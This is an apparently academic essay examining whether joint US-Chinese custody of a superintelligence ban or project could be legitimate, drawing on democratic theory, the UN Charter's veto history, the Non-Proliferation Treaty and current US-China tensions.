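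Chinese citizens vote directly only for the lowest levels of the people's congresses, and no other party may compete with the Communist Party for power. In 2023 the national congress gave Xi Jinping a third term as president by 2,952 votes to none. The government defends the system mainly by its consultations and its results, including a huge fall in poverty. In direct surveys, more than 90% of Chinese respondents usually say they support it, but some may be afraid to say otherwise. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick tested for this fear in a study published in 2024. They asked people how many statements on a list they agreed with, without asking which ones, and added a statement supporting the Party to some people's lists. The difference between the groups' averages gives the level of support without revealing any individual's view. The researchers found support of between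 50% and 70%, which they regard as an upper limit. Many elected governments would welcome that much support, but they can lose office when their support falls.

The United States therefore has the stronger claim to authorisation and answerability, while China's claim rests mostly on serving its people's interests. Neither claim extends to foreigners. A Nigerian can't vote an American president out of office, and higher incomes in Sichuan don't make her better off.

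### The all-affected principle

Many democratic theorists think that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, illustrate the idea with a novel by Neal Stephenson in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet, giving some countries a milder climate and others worse storms. Even if the United States were well governed and its people fully supported him, the countries with worse storms would still seem to deserve a say.

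Superintelligence more clearly affects everyone, since extinction would spare no country. The risk affects people even if the disaster never happens, just as a man who plays Russian roulette with his neighbour's head has done something to the neighbour even if the chamber is empty.

The standard objection is that the principle covers far too much. Robert Dahl, who gave it its best-known modern form, thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion, but he immediately saw difficulties. People in the same city might need votes on different issues, depending on whether schools or zoning affected them. He also quoted a friend in Latin America who suggested, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections. Robert Goodin accepts this sort of conclusion. He would give everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them,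 because nobody can tell whom a decision will affect until it is clear what the decision will be. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one and that it makes the principle useless for its original purpose of drawing boundaries between groups of voters.

This objection is much weaker for the decision to build superintelligence, because that decision affects everyone and nobody has to work out who is affected. The objection still applies to smaller decisions, since it would make no sense to consult Iceland about a medical model in São Paulo.

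Some theorists would give a say only to people whom a law binds. Goodin points out in *Proximity Principle Adieu* that this rule would also extend the vote much further than it goes now. It would not help the two powers either, since the rules of joint custody would bind people in every country.

The principle leaves open how much of a say people should have. Fung and Gray mention the vote, the right to speak in a council, and a duty on decision-makers to review how their decisions affect others. They also describe a modest use of the principle, as a warning that something may be wrong when a decision harms people who cannot influence it, though the remedy need not be a vote. The MIRI draft would satisfy a weak version of the principle for governments that sign, since it at least lets them recommend changes. A world election on superintelligence is unrealistic, but *Equity, Social Justice,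 and the All-Affected Principle* argues, against critics who call the principle unworkable, that it is a claim about who is entitled to inclusion rather than a theory of how to organise politics.

### Agreement between rivals

Defenders of joint custody can concede most of this and rely on the differences between the two powers. The United States holds competitive elections, while China has a single ruling party. China's output per person is about the world average, and the American figure is more than six times as high. Under a consensus rule like the one in the MIRI draft, each could block plans designed to benefit the other, so China would block a superintelligence meant to spread liberal democracy and the United States would block one meant to protect Communist rule. Any plan that survived both vetoes would probably be less partisan than what either country wanted, which gives other states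 a reason to prefer joint custody to control by one power alone.

Agreement between rivals is reassuring only if they have no common interest in a bad result. Two shops that compete fiercely for customers may still agree to raise prices.

British politicians made a similar argument for taxing the American colonies in 1765. They said that the colonists, like the people of Manchester, elected no members of Parliament but had "virtual" representation because members served the whole empire. Daniel Dulany, a Maryland lawyer, replied that nonvoters in Britain shared the interests of voters, so a tax that hurt one group would hurt the other. A tax on the colonies, however, might be popular in Britain because it relieved British taxpayers.

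The governments in Washington and Beijing share the rest of the world's interest in preventing extinction, because their leaders would die with everyone else. But countries' interests differ over how much risk is worth running. Suppose that a country would gain *g* if superintelligence went well and lose *l* if it went catastrophically wrong. Going ahead is worth it, on average, only if the probability of catastrophe is below *g*/(*g* + *l*). A country whose gain would be a tenth as large as its loss could accept a risk of up to 9%, and a country that expected to gain nothing should accept no risk. Two governments that expected most of the gains would therefore tend to go ahead too soon from everyone else's point of view, even if both were sincerely afraid of extinction.

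### Exclusion from the benefits

Third states are in the position of the colonies when it comes to sharing the gains. If a joint project succeeded, the two powers could keep its medicines, inventions and weapons for themselves and forbid anyone else to build a rival system. Their own citizens would then get all of the gains, compared with about 21% if the gains were divided equally among all people. Either government could veto the exclusion, but neither would have a selfish reason to.

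Rivalry between the United States and China might protect other countries better than agreement would. As competitors, each could offer medicines or technology to win allies, whereas partners in a joint project could agree to withhold them. Countries excluded in this way might also remain excluded permanently. A country shut out of an ordinary technology can eventually develop its own, but a superintelligence could also produce most later inventions, leaving excluded countries further behind each year and less able to object.

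Safety is the obvious defence for not sharing a superintelligence, but it is a reason to withhold only some of what a superintelligence could provide, and not, for example, a malaria vaccine. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats access to superintelligent advice as an open question and suggests giving it to a wider range of people while withholding dangerous knowledge, such as how to design biological weapons.

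Domestic politics could make the exclusion of other countries more likely. A June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults found that 43% thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, and 51% expected AI to increase the gap between rich and poor countries. An American president who gave up that lead to help poorer countries would disappoint many voters, so a government that represented Americans better could treat people in other countries worse.

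*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) makes a related complaint about American AI companies, which justify their work by its benefits to people who had no part in deciding what to build or which risks to accept. Two governments that promised to share the benefits later would be open to the same complaint.

The argument from differences supports a prohibition, under which neither power gets superintelligence, much better than it supports a shared project. Even a prohibition could favour the two powers a little. The MIRI draft lets countries keep running their existing AI models, and American and Chinese companies have the best ones.

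### What people say they want

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The statement, reproduced in Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, says the ban should not be lifted before there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The first signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and the American nationalist Steve Bannon. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

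The MIRI draft's suggested conditions for ending its ban are much closer to the scientific condition than to the public one. The statement also does not specify whose support counts or how to measure it. If the public condition required support from two thirds of the people in the United States and China, 14% of humanity would be enough to meet it.

The Future of Life Institute's own poll, reported in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), covered only Americans. Of the 2,000 adults surveyed between 29 September and 5 October 2025, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the present course of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. This goes too far, because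 the 95% could include people who are undecided, or who want regulation but still want to win the race. Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of American voters in another poll, a year later, opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

International surveys have mostly asked about ordinary AI. Gallup found that positive feelings about it outnumbered negative ones in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). This doesn't show support for superintelligence, since many signatories of the statement also want more AI in medicine and science.

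Joint custody would move authority away from the governments that people trust most on AI. In early 2025 Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries, including 28,333 adults outside the United States, how much they trusted various powers to regulate the use of AI effectively. Pew's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) reports that in the median country 53% had at least some trust in the European Union, 37% in the United States and 27% in China. The median for people's own country was 55%, according to Pew's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*.

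China did better in 2026. The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) reports that in seven middle-income countries, a median of 43% trusted China, 35% the United States and 34% the European Union. *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, presents China as the most trusted of the three across 12 countries and regions. The two years' medians come from different sets of countries, so they can't show how far opinion has moved, although a Pew researcher said views of China had improved in many middle-income countries.

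Joint custody would require trust in both powers, and in any country the share of people who trust both can't exceed the share who trust the less trusted one. In 2025 only 13% of Americans and 7% of Japanese trusted China on AI. But in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia, half or more trusted the United States, and more people trusted China than distrusted it. Some people who trust neither power alone might trust them to restrain each other, but none of these surveys covered that possibility. A survey of all the large countries that did would be cheap and would measure acceptance far better than the existing ones.

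### What the two powers could owe to outsiders

Published reasons are the easiest form of accountability to provide. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge distinguishes one-way explanations, like the written opinions of the United States Supreme Court, from exchanges in which both sides ask and answer questions. If the Executive Council refused a Brazilian training run, it could publish its reasons, with dangerous technical details removed, and then be required to answer Brazil's questions. But Brazil could fully understand the decision and still have had no part in making it. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026), writing about the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models, points out that transparency is different from democratic authorisation.

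A right of complaint would give outsiders more. It would be of little use if the Council judged complaints against its own members, as it could under the MIRI draft, so the two powers would have to accept a panel that neither controlled. The panel might be able to make the Council reconsider a decision within a fixed time, but not to lift a safety limit by itself. Complaints could also improve decisions, because people affected by a rule often know things that its makers do not. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) makes this point about AI systems that decide for people, and adds that even a correct decision loses legitimacy without due process.

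The United States and China would have to make a binding commitment to share the benefits before anyone built the system. A promise to be generous later would leave other states dependent on the goodwill of two governments that could prosper without them. Dividing the benefits by population would also make the two powers less tempted to go ahead too soon, because they would gain less while bearing the same risk. However, a generous share would serve people's interests without giving them any say in decisions about the system.

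The two powers' authority could lapse after, say, five years unless a large majority of states, containing a large majority of the world's people, voted to renew it. The MIRI draft already puts a similar time limit on the Director-General's emergency changes. The ban might lapse along with their authority, perhaps at the worst possible moment, so the treaty could keep the ban in force indefinitely and put the time limit only on who administers it. If the renewal vote failed, a larger council would take over.

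## Sovereign equality and the nuclear precedent

A vote every five years would let other states take away the United States and China's authority, but it would not explain how the two countries came to have it. Many governments would object on this point, and the law would support their objection.

Article 2(1) of the United Nations Charter bases the organisation on "the sovereign equality of all its Members", which means that every state has the same legal standing, whatever its size or strength. In 1989 Nauru, a Pacific island with fewer than 10,000 people, sued Australia at the International Court of Justice over phosphate mining that had ruined much of the island, and Australia eventually paid a settlement. Australia has more influence than Nauru, but legal equality means that it can't make law for Nauru. This principle gives the argument from consent a basis in law, because if no state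 may make law for another, a treaty binds only the states that agree to it. A treaty between the United States, China and their partners therefore could not bind a state that stayed out.

Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* of 1969, a treaty creates no obligations for a third state unless that state accepts them expressly and in writing. This rule is among the most secure in international law. A treaty's rules can also become binding on other states through custom, but that requires a general practice that states regard as binding, which two governments can't create by themselves.

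The United States and China both rely on the rule that a treaty binds only the states that consent to it when that rule protects them. In 2018 they joined Russia, Britain and France in declaring that a new treaty banning nuclear weapons would not bind them. That declaration would make it awkward for them to tell Brazil that it had to obey a treaty it had never signed.

### Unequal roles that states have agreed to

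Defenders of joint custody can answer that international law already contains many unequal roles. Five states have a veto in the United Nations Security Council, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) treats the same five differently from all other states. At the International Monetary Fund, the most important decisions need 85% of the votes, so the United States, which holds about 16%, can block them alone.

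The legal scholar Gerry Simpson calls this kind of arrangement "legalised hegemony". In *Great Powers and Outlaw States Redux*, Simpson defines it as a society of states in which a powerful elite holds constitutional privileges, rights and duties. The minor powers recognise the elite's superior status "as a political fact", and the elite's members treat one another as rough equals. An ordinary hegemon needs only strength, but a legalised one also needs other states to accept the rules that give it privileges, and those rules can also limit the privileges.

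This is a good reply to the claim that equality forbids all unequal roles, because equal states are free to create such roles by treaty. Joint custody could therefore become lawful, but only if other states agreed to it, so it matters what persuaded them to accept inequality before.

### The veto at San Francisco

About fifty delegations met in San Francisco in April 1945 to agree on the UN Charter. The great powers had prepared a draft that gave each permanent member of the Security Council a veto. Simpson (2004), in *The Great Powers, sovereign equality and the making of the United Nations*, describes the conference as an attempt to reconcile the great powers' demand for a veto with the smaller states' demand for equality. Mexico's Alfonso García Robles, quoted in TIME, compared the veto to a system for keeping order in the forest by controlling the mice.

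Herbert Evatt, the Australian delegate, made the most careful case against the draft. *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (James, 2024) recounts that he accepted a veto over military action, since the big powers would do the fighting, but objected to "a veto on a talking match". One of his proposals would have required three vetoes to defeat a motion. On 22 May the smaller states sent the sponsoring powers 23 written questions, including who would decide whether a matter was procedural and therefore exempt from the veto. The sponsors took more than two weeks to reply that this decision would be subject to the veto.

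The smaller states did keep the right to have disputes discussed. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, wanted a veto even over discussion, and the Americans refused. Stalin gave way on 6 June, when President Truman's envoy raised the matter in Moscow.

The great powers would not compromise on the veto itself. Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, told the other delegates that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but would also have to report that they had torn up the Charter. He then tore up a copy in front of them. The committee approved the veto by 30 votes to 2, with 15 abstentions.

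It's hard to say how free this consent was. The Nation's *San Francisco Conference* compared the meeting to a tug-of-war in which some small clients pulled alongside their big patrons. But several Latin American governments that had abstained later resented the suggestion that they had done so under pressure. Small states also had good reasons to agree. Every member of the League of Nations had a veto, and Japan had used its veto to block a resolution condemning its invasion of Manchuria. A new body with only five vetoes could do more than the League, though it could do very little without the United States and the Soviet Union as members.

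The Charter also limits the Council. Under Article 24, its authority comes from the members, on whose behalf it acts, and it must report to the General Assembly every year. A decision now needs nine of the fifteen votes, so the five permanent members can't decide anything by themselves and any seven of the ten elected members can block one.

The smaller states were also promised a chance to revise the bargain, and Truman told them in his closing speech that the Charter would be "expanded and improved as time goes on". According to Foreign Policy In Focus' *Momentum Finally to Change the UN Charter*, the American delegate John Foster Dulles acknowledged that they had accepted the Charter only because it provided for a later review. Under Article 109, two thirds of the General Assembly and any nine Council members can call a review conference, and the permanent members cannot veto that decision.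 But as World Federalist Movement's *Reviving Article 109* notes, any amendment still needs ratification by all five permanent members. An amendment in the 1960s enlarged the Council from eleven members to fifteen but did not change the veto. The review conference that the smaller states expected within ten years has never met, and in 2025 campaigners launched a coalition to demand it, according to the Stimson Center (2026).

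James argues that the number of vetoes was not inevitable. France nearly declined a permanent seat, Roosevelt wanted one for Brazil for a while, and Stalin would have preferred that only the United States and the Soviet Union have vetoes. Stalin's idea was the closest anyone came in 1945 to joint control of world security by two powers, and it failed partly because Britain wanted France included and the United States wanted China.

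### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty was made

Twenty-two years later, the United States and the Soviet Union did act as a pair. They were permanent co-chairs of the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, which also included eight non-aligned states. On 24 August 1967 they submitted what the United Nations yearbook calls "identical but separate drafts" of a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Under these drafts, states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 could keep their weapons, and all others would promise never to acquire any.

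President Lyndon Johnson addressed the obvious complaint the same day in his *Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty* (1967). He said that even one nuclear-armed nation was too many, but that the issue was now whether nations would stop a bad situation from getting worse, rather than "whether some have nuclear weapons while others do not".

The co-chairs could not simply impose their text. The US Department of State's *Aide-Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty* explained the draft, and Washington sent it to US embassies in Africa, Asia and Latin America to use in asking for support. According to the US Department of State's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State*, the Soviet co-chair, Alexei Roshchin, conceded that the committee could not endorse a treaty without unanimity, but he thought the co-chairs could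 still find a way to report the draft to the General Assembly.

Other states then changed the draft a good deal. The August text left the article on inspections blank, mentioned disarmament only in its preamble, provided for a single review conference and was to last indefinitely. By the middle of 1968 the non-nuclear states had obtained four important things:

- **Peaceful technology.** Article IV recognises their right to civilian nuclear energy and commits those able to help to do so.
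- **A promise of disarmament.** Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and eliminating nuclear weapons.
- **Regular reviews.** The parties can meet every five years to examine whether everyone is keeping the bargain.
- **A time limit.** The treaty would last 25 years, after which the parties would decide whether to extend it.

Non-nuclear states wanted firm guarantees against nuclear attack, but received only a Security Council resolution that welcomed promises of help. In June 1968 the General Assembly commended the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions.

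The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has worked better than many people expected. President Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and there are nine today. Scher and colleagues count 191 parties to the NPT and credit it with keeping the number of nuclear states down. The non-nuclear parties gained from one another's restraint as well as from the nuclear powers' promises. Egypt, for instance, was safer if Libya also had no bomb.

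### India, China and the ban treaty

India took part in the Geneva negotiations but refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It wanted nuclear and non-nuclear states to have balanced obligations, as a General Assembly resolution had recommended in 1965. The treaty immediately barred other states from acquiring nuclear weapons but only required the existing nuclear states to negotiate on disarmament. Indian officials later called this system "nuclear apartheid". India also had a security reason to refuse, since China had tested a nuclear bomb in 1964, two years after defeating India in a border war.

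India tested a nuclear device in 1974. The main suppliers of nuclear technology responded by restricting their exports, but in 2008 they exempted India from the restrictions on civilian trade. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty penalised India for decades for refusing to join, but they never claimed a right to bomb its reactors.

China denounced the superpowers' nuclear diplomacy even more fiercely. After its first test, Beijing said that it was breaking the nuclear powers' monopoly, and in 1968 its official press called the NPT a fraud that Washington and Moscow had devised together. The People's Republic did not yet hold China's seat at the United Nations and had no part in drafting the treaty. When it joined in 1992, it was recognised as one of the five nuclear-weapon states because it had tested before the treaty's cut-off date. China had several reasons for changing its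 mind, but a state can accept an unequal treaty more easily when it belongs to the favoured group. India could now use much of the argument in the Chinese editorials of 1968 against joint US-Chinese custody of superintelligence.

The nuclear powers usually defend their position by presenting themselves as responsible possessors. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt in 2017, bans possession for every party, however responsible its government. No nuclear-armed state has joined it. The vote shows that most of the world's governments no longer thought they should accept the inequality of 1968 indefinitely, though it doesn't prove that the supporters' view of nuclear weapons is correct.

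### The failed review conference of 2026

The eleventh NPT review conference met for four weeks in April and May 2026, but diplomats from 130 states could not agree on a final document. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons, which the United States insisted on keeping and Iran rejected. Iran also objected that the drafters had removed an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under international inspection.

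The 11th NPT Review Conference was the third in a row to end without agreement. The United States had blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and Russia had done so in 2022 over references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes more narrowly that these conferences should not focus on regional issues. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, found that by late November the disagreements extended to every part of the treaty's bargain.

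The treaty remains in force, and its members' obligations do not depend on a final document. But states that gave up nuclear weapons in return for a regular chance to hold the nuclear powers to account have gone sixteen years without an agreed result. The dispute over Iran also bears on joint custody, because Scher and colleagues cite the American and Israeli strikes of June 2025 as a precedent for the Protective Actions in their draft.

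### The price of accepting inequality

Most states accepted the unequal terms of the 1945 UN Charter and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty when they could consent to them, received something in return, were promised that the terms would change, and kept a forum for their complaints. The MIRI draft agreement offers some version of each of these conditions.

| | Security Council | Non-Proliferation Treaty | MIRI draft agreement |
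|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | States ratify the Charter | States join or stay out; India, Israel and Pakistan never joined | States join, or lose access to AI chips and may face force if suspected |
| Return benefit | An organisation that can act against aggression | Civilian nuclear technology and fewer nuclear-armed neighbours | Protection from superintelligence, existing AI models and access to chips |
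| Promise of change | A review of the Charter | Disarmament talks and, until 1995, an expiry date | An end to the ban when development is safe |
| Forum for complaint | The General Assembly and open discussion in the Council | A review conference every five years | A review conference every three years and complaints to the Executive Council |

Governments would sign the MIRI draft under more pressure than they faced with the NPT in 1968, and with less chance to change it first. India and Mexico took part in negotiations while the NPT was still a draft, whereas MIRI frames its draft as a bilateral agreement that other nations would join later. Parties would also be agreeing in advance to whatever the two powers later decided. Under the Vienna Convention, an amendment normally doesn't bind a party that rejects it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. The UN Charter does, but its amendments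 need ratification by two thirds of the members, while amendments to the MIRI draft would need only the Executive Council's consent.

The MIRI draft would also be harder to leave than the NPT. A state can leave the NPT on three months' notice. Under the MIRI draft, it would have to give twelve months' notice and disable or hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines.

The threat of force could even invalidate some signatures. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state signs it because of a threat of force that violates the principles of the UN Charter. Economic pressure probably doesn't count. If a government joined because it expected its data centres to be bombed otherwise, the validity of its signature would depend on whether the bombing would have been lawful.

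**Return benefit.** The main benefit would be protection from extinction, which is worth more than anything offered in 1968. But a successful ban would protect non-members just as well, so this is a better reason for wanting the ban to exist than for joining it. Only members would get access to chips, but that benefit is partly artificial, because many states can already buy chips and would lose them only if the members cut them off. Under the draft, the members of the Executive Council would pay the regular budget, so ordinary parties would not have to.

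Neither the shared project nor the pair of national projects has a draft text to assess. Either would have to offer other states much more, because those states would face both the danger from superintelligence and exclusion from control over it.

**Promise of change.** The draft's ban would end eventually, but the draft does not commit the United States and China to share their authority before then. Like the draft NPT that the United States and the Soviet Union submitted in August 1967, it has no expiry date. The final NPT had an initial term of 25 years, which gave the non-nuclear states some bargaining power in 1995. They agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely in return for stronger reviews and a resolution on the Middle East, and have had less to bargain with since.

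Other governments would also remember how the two powers have treated their promise to pursue disarmament under Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and Russia have dismantled most of the warheads they held in the 1980s. But New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, and by American estimates China's arsenal has more than doubled since 2020. A promise to share authority would therefore need a deadline and a consequence for missing it, and a regular renewal vote would provide both.

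A state may join a Security Council debate without a vote if the Council agrees that the debate specially affects its interests, and the Council must invite any state that is party to a dispute it is considering. When the Council votes on settling a dispute peacefully, the parties must abstain. The MIRI draft has no such rule for its Executive Council. A wronged state could still complain to the General Assembly, since joint custody would not abolish the United Nations, but the Assembly could only make recommendations.

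Courts would probably not help much either. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, brought cases at the International Court of Justice against all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to pursue disarmament. The cases against the United States and China never began because neither accepted the court's jurisdiction. Three other cases went ahead, but the court dismissed them without deciding whether those states had broken an obligation to pursue disarmament. A forum for complaints about joint custody would therefore need both powers to accept its jurisdiction before any dispute arose.

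### Coercing states that never agreed

Better drafting could fix many of these problems for states that join, but not for states that stay out, because they would have accepted none of the terms.

Some measures against other states need more justification than others. A state is generally free not to sell its chips, and Brazil has no general right to buy them from Nvidia. The pressure is much greater when every major supplier refuses at once in order to change a country's policy, but there is a precedent, since nuclear suppliers did much the same to India. Sabotage and military strikes need the most justification, because Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids force against any state's territory or independence.

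The draft relies on the exception for self-defence, which Article 51 of the Charter allows "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers extend this to an attack that is about to happen, but a training run that might lead to a dangerous system is much further from an armed attack. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, it argued that it was preventing a future nuclear threat, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. Simpson suggests that preventive self-defence could be seen as an attempt to extend legalised hegemony. This seems right in practice, because only a few states can bomb a distant data centre, and the right to take Protective Actions would be of little use to a state like Uruguay.

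Scher and colleagues also point to the sanctions that the Security Council imposed on North Korea in 2006, after it had left the NPT and tested a weapon. This is a good precedent for coercing a state outside a treaty, but a poor one for letting two powers do it. North Korea's obligation came from the UN Charter rather than the NPT, because it had joined the United Nations, whose members agree in Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions.

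The Security Council could order a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, much as it ordered all states in 2004 to adopt laws keeping weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state actors. The ban would bind nearly every country, whether or not it had agreed to it. But the United States and China would not control the decision alone, because they would need at least seven more votes and no veto from Russia, Britain or France.

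The moral argument for coercion is stronger than the legal one, and sovereign equality helps support it. The same principle that bars Brazil from making law for India also bars India from risking Brazilian lives. A government that builds superintelligence exposes every other country to a risk that none of them accepted, so it can't object to being stopped on the grounds of its own lack of consent alone. Grave danger to others can therefore justify some coercion of a non-party.

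That permission is hard to keep within limits. Suppose that a strike on a data centre would kill 200 people, and that a superintelligence built there might kill all 8.2 billion people alive. Counting only expected deaths, the strike would be justified if it removed a risk of more than about one in 41 million. Nobody can estimate such risks that precisely, so a government that wanted to attack could nearly always claim that the risk was high enough. Including the chance that the strike started a war would raise the threshold, but the attacker would be estimating that chance too.

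The evidence and who judges it matter more than the size of the possible harm. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist. The MIRI draft's demand for credible evidence is a useful safeguard, but the draft's presumption about unauthorised training weakens that safeguard, since dozens of models above the main limit have caused no catastrophe. Crossing the limit may justify an inspection, but not an air strike.

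A defensible rule would allow force only against a particular project, and only after states other than the attacker had examined the evidence and the target had refused inspection. If an emergency left no time for the full procedure, a body the attacker did not control should review the strike afterwards. The rule would have to apply to every state, and at present laboratories in the United States and China would face much more scrutiny under it than any in Brazil.

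### Where the nuclear comparison fails

By 1967 five countries had tested nuclear weapons, and no treaty was going to make them all disarm at once, so Johnson could present inequality as a concession to facts. But nobody has superintelligence yet. Scher and colleagues note this difference and cite a 1995 protocol banning blinding laser weapons as a precedent for stopping a technology before it spreads.

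That precedent supports a ban more than it supports two custodians, because the protocol applies equally to all its parties. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Outer Space Treaty in January 1967, seven months before they submitted their nuclear drafts. That treaty also gives the superpowers no special position, and it forbids every party to put nuclear weapons in orbit. States can agree on equal rules for a weapon that none of them has yet, because no state has to give it up.

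A prohibition would be fairer than the NPT in one respect, since the United States and China would give up superintelligence along with everyone else. The remaining inequality would be that they administered the ban. A shared project to build superintelligence would deliberately create a division between possessors and non-possessors, whereas the nuclear division existed before the NPT.

The NPT also survived when India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons outside it. Scher and colleagues think that a single superintelligence built anywhere would be as dangerous as a massive nuclear exchange. If they are right, an agreement on superintelligence could not leave alone a state that was determined to refuse, as the NPT left India alone, so joint custody would rely on coercion more often. Its designers would therefore have a practical as well as a moral reason to offer terms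 that few states would want to refuse.

Those terms would have to be generous, because the benefits of superintelligence could be much wider than those of nuclear technology. A country that gave up the bomb could still have power stations and radiotherapy, although the equipment that enriches uranium for a reactor can also enrich it for a weapon. The useful and dangerous abilities of superintelligence may be even harder to separate, since a system that could design new medicines might also be able to design new diseases. A binding promise by the two powers to share the benefits of a joint project would have to cover far more than a promise to share civilian nuclear technology.

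## Distrust between Washington and Beijing

Even terms that few states would refuse would be worthless if the two custodians broke them. The United States and China would each have to keep to a ban, or to common rules, while suspecting the other of secretly racing ahead. The objection from distrust runs as follows:

1. Each of the two governments expects the other to cheat.
2. A government that expects its partner to cheat will cheat too, so as not to fall behind.
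3. If both cheat, joint custody will not prevent a reckless race to superintelligence.
4. Other states have no reason to obey an arrangement that fails at its purpose.
5. So other states would have no reason to obey joint custody.

The fourth premise is consistent with most tests of legitimacy. On Raz's account, for example, Brazil should obey the United States and China as custodians only if doing so helps it act on its own reasons. If the two governments were secretly racing each other, Brazil would give up some of its own AI research by obeying them and be no safer. Any weak points in the argument are in the first three premises.

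### Two meanings of "strategic stability"

After their summit in Beijing in May 2026, both governments said they wanted "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing* compares their accounts and finds that they meant different things by the phrase. The White House emphasised practical gains, such as sales of aircraft and farm products and two new boards to manage trade and investment disputes. For the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, stability also meant keeping competition within "proper limits" and respecting China's "core interests". In its account, Beijing called Taiwan the most important issue in the relationship, while the White House fact sheet did not mention it.

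Joint stewards have to agree on what counts as a breach, even though vague wording is often useful in diplomacy. If Washington sold weapons to Taiwan, Beijing might conclude that the United States had broken the agreement and expel American chip inspectors, while Washington would consider the sale unrelated to the agreement.

The summit also came amid hostile acts between the two countries. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* lists several from the preceding weeks, including American sanctions on three Chinese firms whose satellite imagery had helped Iran strike American forces. When Washington sanctioned Chinese refineries for buying Iranian oil, Beijing ordered companies not to comply with the sanctions.

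By September some of the summit's commercial promises were in doubt as well. *Xi Comes to Washington* (Harding, 2026) notes that Chinese soybean purchases had only recently picked up. The Boeing sale was reportedly falling apart because China feared depending on technical support that Washington could later restrict. Harding writes for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposes selling China more advanced chips. Still, if China hesitates to rely on the United States for technical support for its aircraft, it would surely hesitate to rely on it for protection from superintelligence.

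Liu also doubts that Beijing wants to manage the world jointly with Washington. China's leaders like the status of being America's main counterpart but have little desire to take on the burden of enforcement. In the Iran war, Washington wanted China's help in solving the crisis, but Beijing wanted to avoid getting trapped in it. A custodian with that attitude might keep its own promises but do little to stop a third state from building a dangerous system.

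### Distillation, chips and Taiwan

In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. Shortly before the May summit, a White House memorandum accused actors based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil American models. In September three American security agencies called such efforts "aggressive, malicious", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry replied that the accusations were groundless, that many AI companies use distillation, and that the United States was trying to monopolise the industry.

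The ministry is right that distillation is common, since developers regularly distil their own large models into smaller ones, but the American complaint is about copying a competitor's model against its owner's wishes. Much of the evidence is in company records that outsiders can't see, so an outside government such as Indonesia's has no good way to judge the dispute. If the two powers shared custody of superintelligence, they would have to settle many such disputes.

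Export controls have made both sides suspicious of the same chips. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes reports that the United States had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each. All 750,000 chips together would provide more than a third as much AI compute as China had at the end of 2025. Washington required a share of the revenue and wanted the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which made Chinese officials worry about tampering and backdoors. Nvidia had delivered none of the chips by late May.

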